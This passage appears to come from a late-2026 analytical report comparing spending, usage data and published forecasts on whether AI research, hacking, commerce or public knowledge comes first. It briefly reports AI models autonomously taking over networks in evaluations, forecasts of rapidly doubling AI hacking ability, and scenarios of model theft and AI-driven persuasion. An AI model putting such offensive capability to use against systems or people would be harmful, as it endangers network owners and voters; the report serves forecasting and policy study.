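NATO's members have made a much larger promise that includes cybersecurity. They agreed to raise military spending to 5% of GDP within a decade, including 1.5% of GDP for indirect needs. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the 1.5% can also cover energy, supply chains and logistics. A country with a GDP of $1 trillion could therefore meet the 1.5% target by spending $15 billion on bridges and power lines, without buying any cyberdefense.

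American civilian agencies are not getting an increase like the military's. GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget*, an analysis for government contractors, finds that their cybersecurity budget rose by $168 million, or 1.4%, in 2026. The 2027 request would return it to nearly its 2025 level, which was about $12 billion judging by these figures. Some of the work may have moved into classified programs.

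Private organizations pay for most computer security. In July 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that organizations worldwide would spend $240 billion on it in 2026. That total includes firewalls, consultants and staff training as well as AI, so it doesn't show how much AI defense costs. Even the $104 million that Anthropic promised for Project Glasswing is small by comparison.

### Public knowledge

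Governments already spend heavily on open research. The US National Institutes of Health has a budget of about $48 billion a year, and since July 2025 it has required papers on research it funds to be free to read as soon as they are published. Most of this money pays for laboratories and scientists, not AI.

Budget requests can mislead here too. The administration asked for about $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2026, a cut of more than half, but Congress approved $8.75 billion.

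Programs that apply AI to science are much smaller. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' data and supercomputers with AI models. The next month, the department announced more than $320 million for it. At about the same time, Britain announced up to £137 million for AI in science, and the European Union started a €107 million pilot.

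Not all of the $320 million will produce public knowledge, because the Genesis Mission also serves national security and some of its company partners will want to keep their results private. It is safer to count the money as spending on knowledge, an unknown share of which will be public.

Philanthropists pay for some of the most clearly public work. The AI for Math Fund, run by Renaissance Philanthropy with money from the trading firm XTX Markets, awarded $18 million to 29 projects in 2025. Many of them build open tools or data for proving theorems. The Future of Life Foundation ran a 12-week fellowship that year for about 30 people building AI tools for human reasoning. It offered each $25,000 to $50,000, or roughly $0.8 million to $1.5 million in all. Metaculus offers $175,000 a year in prizes for forecasting bots.

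Larger sums may follow. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI. Some of that could pay for open science and some for computer security, so nobody can classify the money until the foundation makes the grants.

### Commerce

AI companies' sales are far larger than any of these programs. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its revenue had reached a rate of $14 billion a year. Its coding agent, Claude Code, accounted for more than $2.5 billion of that, or about 18%.

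Coding's total share of Anthropic's revenue is probably higher, because other companies buy access to Anthropic's models and resell it inside their own programming tools, and Claude Code's revenue doesn't include what they pay. If another quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from these companies, coding would account for about 43%. It's also impossible to tell from the revenue how much of the coding is security work, since customers pay the same price whether they ask an agent to check a program for mistakes or build a website.

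Companies have also used a lot of their computing power for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development and about $2 billion on answering users. By this estimate, most of the research and development money paid for experiments rather than the final training of released models.

The split may have changed since 2024, because serving customers takes more computing power as their number grows and they leave agents running for hours. Even so, the 2024 split supports the idea that AI research could come before both hacking and public knowledge. Some of that research will also improve hacking, as spending on coding does.

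### What people use AI for

The best evidence about ordinary users comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI. They used a model to sort a large sample of messages into categories so that no person read them. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week.

Requests for information, such as questions about people, news, products and recipes, made up 24% of the messages, up from 14% a year earlier. About 29% asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or advice, and 24% concerned writing. Only 4.2% concerned computer programming.

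These shares of the weekly total come to about 4.3 billion messages seeking information and 760 million about programming. Most of the information-seeking messages weren't public-knowledge use, because only the person who asked saw the answer. The category also doesn't measure whether the answers were true.

The study covered only consumer accounts, which makes coding look rarer than it is. Anthropic's Economic Index found in September 2025 that computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 36% of conversations on Claude's website and 44% of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

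*State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, examined traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so these figures overstate how common coding is among AI users in general, but coding also uses far more tokens than conversation.

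Suppose 1,000 people each ask where to vote, using 1,000 tokens each, and one programmer has an agent repair a large program, using two million tokens. At $3 per million tokens, the questions cost $3 and the repair costs $6. The programmer made one of the 1,001 requests but accounts for two-thirds of both the tokens and the money. If the agent instead runs on an open-weight model that costs $0.30 per million tokens, the repair costs $0.60 and accounts for only a sixth of the money, though still two-thirds of the tokens.

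Hacking is harder to find in such data than voting or programming. None of these studies separates requests to find flaws in one's own code from requests to attack someone else's, and an intelligence agency can run models on computers whose traffic no researcher will see.

### The ledger

The amounts in the table cover different periods, countries and kinds of spending, so they don't add up to a meaningful total.

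| Year | Amount | What it includes | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2027 | $138 million | Cyber Command's AI line, for attack, defense and intelligence | Requested | Breaking Defense |
| FY2027 | $7.7 billion | US military cyberspace operations of all kinds | Requested | MeriTalk |
| 2025 | $1 billion | Offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific, over several years | Enacted | One Big Beautiful Bill Act |
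| FY2027 | $46 billion | Military AI infrastructure, over several years | Requested, outside the annual budget | Greenberg Traurig |
| FY2027 | $12.1 billion | Security of US military networks and weapons, among other things | Requested | MeriTalk |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | NATO's yearly cyberdefense | Official's statement | InternetUA |
| 2026 | $240 billion | Worldwide security spending by organizations | Forecast | Gartner |
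| 2025 | $320 million | US program for AI in science | Announced | Department of Energy |
| FY2026 | $8.75 billion | National Science Foundation, all subjects | Enacted | US Congress |
| 2025 | $18 million | AI tools and data for mathematics | Awarded | AI for Math Fund |
| 2026 | $175,000 a year | Prizes for forecasting bots | Offered | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | $14 billion a year | Anthropic's revenue from all uses | Company's figure | Anthropic |
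| 2024 | $7 billion | OpenAI's computing, about $5 billion of it for research | Estimate | Epoch AI |

### Which use comes first by spending?

Commerce is the largest use by total volume. Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 was about 100 times Cyber Command's AI request for the following year. Even if secret programs spent 20 times that request, their spending would equal only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Private epistemic use is a substantial part of the commercial total, because many customers pay for answers and explanations.

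Military AI as a whole receives far more government money than AI for science, even if Congress refuses the $46 billion. For hacking alone, the published figure is smaller than the one for science, with $138 million for Cyber Command's AI line and $320 million for the Genesis Mission. But the Genesis money may cover several years of work and the Cyber Command money only one, and neither goes entirely to the use it represents here. A fairly modest secret hacking program would also reverse the order. We can say only that governments have strong reasons to fund offensive AI and plenty of room for it in their secret budgets.

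Public results seem well funded if all open research counts, but very little money seems to go to AI tools that help the public judge what is true. The philanthropic programs for mathematics, reasoning and forecasting total no more than tens of millions of dollars, most of it for mathematics. Mathematics also has the most reliable ways to check answers, so donors, like developers, seem to favor work that is easy to check.

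Changing this would not take much money. In the earlier example, health ministries might promise $10 million for accurate cholera forecasts. That would be about 7% of Cyber Command's AI request and 57 times what Metaculus offers to forecasting bots in a year.

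## How do the competing forecasts compare with the record?

By December 2026 there is enough evidence to score parts of several published forecasts of what AI will change first. The forecasts that expected AI research and hacking ability to come early look fairly accurate so far. A forecast from 2021 that AI propaganda would have divided the internet by now looks wrong. It is harder to score the idea that AI will first improve how people find out what is true, because good tools exist but it's difficult to see whether they have improved any decisions.

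### What the forecasters expected

In 2024, Finnveden did not predict which use would come first, but could easily imagine two outcomes. In one, leading AI projects work steadily on making their models good forecasters and strategic analysts, and share those abilities with other important institutions. In the other, they use AI almost entirely for other tasks, such as technical research. Finnveden took the ease of imagining both as a hint that people's actions will decide between them, but admitted that it might only reflect ignorance.

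Forethought described three possible paths in December 2025:

- In a *silent intelligence explosion*, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very fast, and the world suddenly faces extremely advanced systems.
- In a *turbocharged economy*, AI agents take on larger and larger tasks and many industries grow. People learn by trial and error to handle the agents, and the intelligence explosion comes later.
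- In *epistemics first*, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works in the background, more like plumbing than like a tool that someone picks up for a job.

Forethought considers epistemics a key early change, and thinks people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. But it is more confident that the order of these changes matters than that its predicted order is right. AI could also change epistemics first but for the worse, if assistants mislead the people who rely on them.

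In an April 2025 study, CSET predicted that AI might have some of its largest and earliest effects in cybersecurity, because developers can train and test its hacking skills so quickly. CSET did not predict that attackers would benefit first. It collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 more about what such conflict is like, then considered how AI would change each one. It identified 44 expected effects but reached no single answer about which side gains.

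The most detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trying to stay ahead of its rivals and China. OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research, because a company that automates more of that research improves faster. The training that teaches its model to write code and use the web also makes it a good hacker. In late 2026, the US Department of Defense quietly hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, though bureaucracy slows the process.

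In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly and unevenly, as they did earlier technologies. A follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, clarifies that this argument is mainly about jobs. Before AI can replace an accountant, somebody has to build a product, reorganize the office and satisfy regulators. The argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. One could therefore accept the forecast of slow adoption in offices and still expect AI to change hacking quickly.

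### Predicted and measured hacking ability

Dean (2025) quantified the hacking forecast in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. A model with a "hacking horizon" of one hour can do half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five professionals an hour. The table gives Dean's figures for the best model inside the leading American company. The last column shows how fast the horizon would have to double to get from one row to the next.

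| Date | Hacking horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | – |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 1 month |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 2 weeks |

Over the two years to December 2026, these figures imply a doubling about every 4.9 months. AISI estimated 4.7 months from its own tests in February 2026, and the models it tested next exceeded that trend. Dean's forecast of the speed was therefore about right or slightly too low.

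The level is harder to check because five hours of work by five people is 25 hours of expert work, and the longest task in AISI's test takes one expert only 12. Mythos Preview solved all the longest tasks on every attempt, so its horizon was probably well past 12 hours, but the test can't show whether it had reached 25. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of the Zero Energy network might settle the question if somebody measured how long five good human attackers would need to do the same.

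The rows for 2027 are much more speculative. Dean first extrapolated scores on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions. Models would soon solve all of them, so for later dates Dean assumed hacking ability would rise with the speed of AI research. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of that research by the end of 2026 and multiplies it by 1,000 a year later. If AI research speeds up much less than that, the hacking figures for 2027 will be far too high, even though the figures for 2026 were good.

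In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* judged that AI was very strong at helping human hackers but that its ability to hack alone was unclear. Later evidence suggests almost the opposite. RAND's small trial of 2025 models found little measurable benefit to people, while AISI found newer models that could take over whole networks by themselves.

### Is AI research coming first?

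*AI 2027* has been right about more than hacking, but events are running behind its schedule. AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, estimated in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By the summer, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the figure at roughly 70% to 90%. At 75%, a change predicted to take a year would take 16 months.

Others have reached conclusions similar to the forecasters' grading of their own work, which may be generous. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside tally from April, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were either too early to test or only starting to come true. FutureSearch (2026) may be stronger evidence, because its forecasters had examined the models behind the scenario and expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention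 to make progress slower. A year later they found many of the predictions "scarily close" to reality.

In the scenario, China's government starts merging the country's AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026. The summer update found no sign of this, although it judged the scenario about right in putting Chinese models six months behind. If rivalry between states drives investment in hacking, the fact that China's government hasn't yet made AI a national emergency is a reason to expect that investment to grow more slowly than the scenario suggests.

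The central prediction, that AI will take over AI research, hasn't fully come true. The update tries to date an important step toward it, a model so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Let *u* be how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simplest version of the forecast assumes that *u* − 1, the extra speed, doubles at a steady rate:

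months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target *u* − 1) / (present *u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present speed of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives the spring of 2028.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Anthropic's staff said in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. If the forecast starts from that fourfold speedup in April and uses the 3.5-month doubling time that the update gets after correcting for one unusually strong model, the date moves up to early 2027. But employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and one trial that the update cites measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. So AI fairly clearly helps with AI research already, but it is unclear how soon it could do the programming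 alone.

Other forecasters have erred in both directions. Respondents to a survey analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected the best model to score 88% on a well-known programming test by the end of 2025. AI Futures Project gives the real figure as 81%, but reports that the same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. By early March 2026, a January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete looked clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

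### The missing propaganda

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a similar story about the five years ahead, *What 2026 looks like*. It was right about a surprising amount, including the move from ever larger models to models that work longer on each answer. The misuse it describes in most detail is propaganda. It predicted that companies and political campaigns would write many versions of an article, survey the readers, and train a model on whichever version moved opinion the way they wanted. By 2026 the internet would have split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and most people would stay inside one of them.

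There would be only a few territories because good models are expensive. A small religious group could build its own email, social network and news service, but they would work badly. Most small organizations would use a large company's models and accept the opinions that came with them.

Kokotajlo says "I basically missed this" in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He used to attribute the mistake to governments, companies and campaigns being slower to misuse AI than he feared, but he is no longer sure. He also thinks he extrapolated too far from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be openly taking the left's side. Several later became neutral or switched sides.

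The argument about ground truth suggests another reason, which Kokotajlo and Collier touch on. To train a model this way, a company has to measure whether each reader changed their mind, and do it fast enough to be useful, which is much harder than checking whether an exploit ran. Researchers such as Hackenburg and colleagues can measure this in an experiment, but a company can't easily survey every user after every conversation.

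AI did gain the ability to persuade voters. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* reports that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift voters' preferences more than professional campaign videos do, and cites experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Because the researchers arranged these conversations, the experiments don't measure how often campaigns use chatbots this way or whether voters would stay for the conversation.

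Kokotajlo says that the effects of AI propaganda might be negligible or exactly as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. The people who run networks of fake accounts know more about their effects, but they don't publish what they know. Anyone could check the prediction of separate internets, however, and it failed.

### The scores

The table compares each forecast with the record on the four measures of "first". "Too early" means there isn't yet enough evidence to judge, and a dash means the forecast makes no clear prediction.

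| Forecast | Ability | Spending | Access | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden: steady investment in forecasting | Happened: AI matches expert forecasters on short-term questions | Not so far, on published figures | Not so far: some of the best systems trade privately | Too early |
| Forethought: silent intelligence explosion | Too early | – | – | Not silent: AI had visible effects first |
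| Forethought: turbocharged economy | Partly happened: agents do long tasks | Happened: commerce leads | Happened: companies can buy strong agents | Too early |
| Forethought: epistemics first | Partly happened: weaker on policy questions | Not so far | Partly happened: hundreds of millions ask AI for information | Too early |
| CSET: cybersecurity early | Happened, with mathematics alongside | – | – | Early effects happened; too early to call them the largest |
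| *AI 2027*: AI research first, hacking alongside | Happened for hacking; partly for research | Happened, but was already true | Happened: developers use models before the public | Too early |
| *What 2026 looks like*: propaganda | Happened in experiments | Unknown, because much of it would be secret | – | Divided internet did not happen; hidden influence unknown |
| *AI as Normal Technology*: slow adoption | – | – | – | Too early |

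Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already used most of its computing budget for research in 2024. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so its claim that AI companies put research first described something they were already doing. Dean's figures for hacking ability were riskier, so their success deserves more credit.

Finnveden's forecast was also hard to prove wrong, because it allowed for two possible futures. The record so far looks more like the one in which AI projects mostly do technical work. Models became good forecasters anyway, apparently because they got better at reasoning in general. This doesn't contradict the essay, which was about what companies would work on, but it makes the choice between the two futures matter less for short-term forecasting than it seemed to in 2024.

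Forecasting and hacking are nearly tied in the ability column, so CSET and Forethought can both claim to have picked an early use. The uses differ much more in spending, with commerce far ahead and public forecasting far behind, which favors a turbocharged economy over epistemics first. But the turbocharged path requires AI to speed up growth in industries across the economy, and high sales don't show that this is happening.

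Effects are the hardest to judge, partly because they started recently. AI has already led software makers to fix flaws at a record rate, contributed to an outage at the NSA, and made some attacks cheaper. It's hard to name a public decision that an AI forecast has changed on a similar scale. This may mean that hacking is coming first when judged by its effects, or that the news is more likely to cover a software fix than a forecast's influence on a minister.

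Surveys of experts offer limited help with this question. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that a panel questioned in April and May expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than the panel had expected nine months earlier. But a rating of AI's total impact doesn't show which use the panelists expect to come first.

Dean's workshop polls are more specific. In November 2024, 21 of 27 people (78%) at an AI security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model before 2030. A foreign intelligence agency would then have a strong model before the public did, without any of the developer's safeguards. The sample is small, and people who attend security workshops may worry more about theft than others do. The deadline is also more than three years away.

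### Can anyone choose the order?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, even if they can't stop any of them. He called this *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

Suppose engineers will invent two tools this year, one that writes exploits and one that writes reliable patches. If the exploit tool arrives in March and the patch tool in August, defenders can't keep up with attackers for five months. If funders can reverse those dates, defenders have five months to fix their software before the exploit tool arrives. Both tools exist by December either way, but the world may have suffered much less damage if the patch tool came first.

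In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. It favors fast technological progress but concentrates it on tools that help people protect themselves, preferably without a central authority. He included protection against disease, computer break-ins and misleading information. He separated the last two because reasonable people usually agree about who the attacker is in a break-in, but often disagree over a misleading article. One of his examples is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds a correction to a post only if people who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

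These ideas cover both software repair and tools for public knowledge. The record shows that people can at least partly choose the order for software repair. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to defenders gave Mozilla time to repair Firefox, and governments made comparable choices when they opened GPS and the Landsat archive. But the defenders' head start lasted only months, and neither Project Glasswing nor OpenAI's similar scheme was designed for forecasters or fact-checkers.

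To improve public knowledge, Finnveden proposes having AI write and mark forecasting questions, and running experiments to find out which kinds of argument lead people to the truth when nobody can easily check it. AI companies could also set up their own forecasting teams. Outsiders may eventually be unable to compete with the models that companies keep for themselves, so Finnveden wants somebody inside the companies to be working on this already. Work with governments would come later, because governments are harder to work with and the tools should be good first.

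One reason to build a good AI forecaster early is that a company's leaders may see it and invest in a better one. It could serve this purpose even if it is soon obsolete. Finnveden isn't sure this would work, because leaders may judge AI by how clever it seems in general and ignore a demonstration of one skill.

The most serious objection is that general progress in AI will overtake such projects. The field's "bitter lesson" is that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods which build in human expertise. Suppose a charity spends two years writing rules that improve a forecasting system's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. If the next general model scores 0.17 without any rules, and the rules don't help it, the charity has gained only a few months of slightly better forecasts.

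Something similar happened to the Metaculus bots, which caught up with the Pros within a year, apparently because the general models behind them improved. Finnveden therefore advises funders not to spend money on what companies have strong reasons to build, such as agents that work for longer, and to fund methods that improve as computing gets cheaper.

But a better general model still lacks a public record of its cholera forecasts and the trust of a health ministry, and someone still has to decide to publish the forecasts. If general progress now brings ability with almost no extra work, donors can fund those things instead. So the objection is strong against projects that try to make AI more capable, but fairly weak against projects that publish its answers and test them.

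Better truth-finding tools might also make AI more capable in general, including at hacking. A model that can predict well which experiments will work could speed up AI research, and a model that is good at strategic analysis could help a spy agency choose its targets. Finnveden expects work on forecasting to partly increase what models can do and partly make their existing knowledge easier to use, but isn't fully confident about the overall effect.

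Suppose a $10 million project brings good public forecasting forward by six months but also brings the next level of hacking forward by one. Public knowledge gains five months relative to hacking, but software maintainers have one month less to prepare. That's probably a good trade if governments use the forecasts to prepare better, and a bad one if nobody reads them. If the project brought hacking forward by four months instead, it would be hard to justify.

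A side effect that large seems unlikely, because $10 million is about 0.14% of what OpenAI alone spent on computing in 2024. The two objections also partly cancel out, because if general progress is fast enough to outweigh a small project's effects, the project can't be adding much to that progress. The exception would be a cheap new training method that every company copied. Funders can largely avoid this risk by paying for published forecasts, tests and audits, which show how good a model is without doing much to improve it.

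In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan recommends that governments "Promote diffusion, not innovation" by helping people use the technology that exists, for example through training and open data. Narayanan also argues that trying to keep AI out of people's hands makes shocks more sudden. On this view, a clinic that has adapted to steadily stronger attacks is better off than one that first encounters a strong hacking model when criminals already have it.

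This is a reasonable criticism of relying only on restricted access. It is a weaker argument against giving defenders a short head start, because Firefox's users benefited from Mozilla's repairs whether or not they knew about the model. Narayanan's advice fits the record on public knowledge well, since good forecasters already exist but few people seem to use them.

### What to watch for

The table lists future events that would favor one forecast over the others. It includes only events that outsiders could observe, because the public can't check secret budgets or private tools.

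| Forecast | Events that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Finnveden: steady investment in forecasting | A leading AI company reports a large, lasting budget for forecasting, or gives its best forecaster to a government and opposition parties at the same time |
| Forethought: silent intelligence explosion | AI abilities jump within weeks while productivity and employment barely change |
| Forethought: turbocharged economy | Productivity rises in many industries while AI research still needs people |
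| Forethought: epistemics first | Ministries or central banks publish AI forecasts, keep score, and change decisions because of them |
| CSET: cybersecurity early | Insurance claims and repair costs from hacking change sharply before AI has a comparable effect elsewhere |
| *AI 2027*: AI research first | A leading company stops needing human programmers, and hacking ability starts doubling in weeks |
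| *What 2026 looks like*: propaganda | Leaked records show a platform or campaign training models on changes in its users' opinions |
| *AI as Normal Technology*: slow adoption | Test scores keep rising until 2030, but most workplaces change no faster than they did with earlier technologies |

CSET's forecast doesn't depend on whether attackers or defenders win, so a large fall in insurance claims would support it as much as a large rise would. The direction of the change matters for judging which side is ahead.

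Dean's forecast, which has the nearest date, is that by April 2027 the best model should be able to do half of the hacking tasks that take five top professionals 24 hours (120 hours of expert work). AISI would need tasks ten times as long as its current longest one to check this. If the horizon is still doubling every four or five months in the spring, AI research probably hasn't sped up as *AI 2027* predicted, even if hacking remains on its earlier trend.

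Progress could also be slower than forecast because governments or companies deliberately slow it down. Since the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-forecasters have stated their dates on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a missed date after a deliberate slowdown would not show that their forecast was wrong. It would be evidence that people can change when the uses of advanced AI arrive, but not that they can change which comes first.
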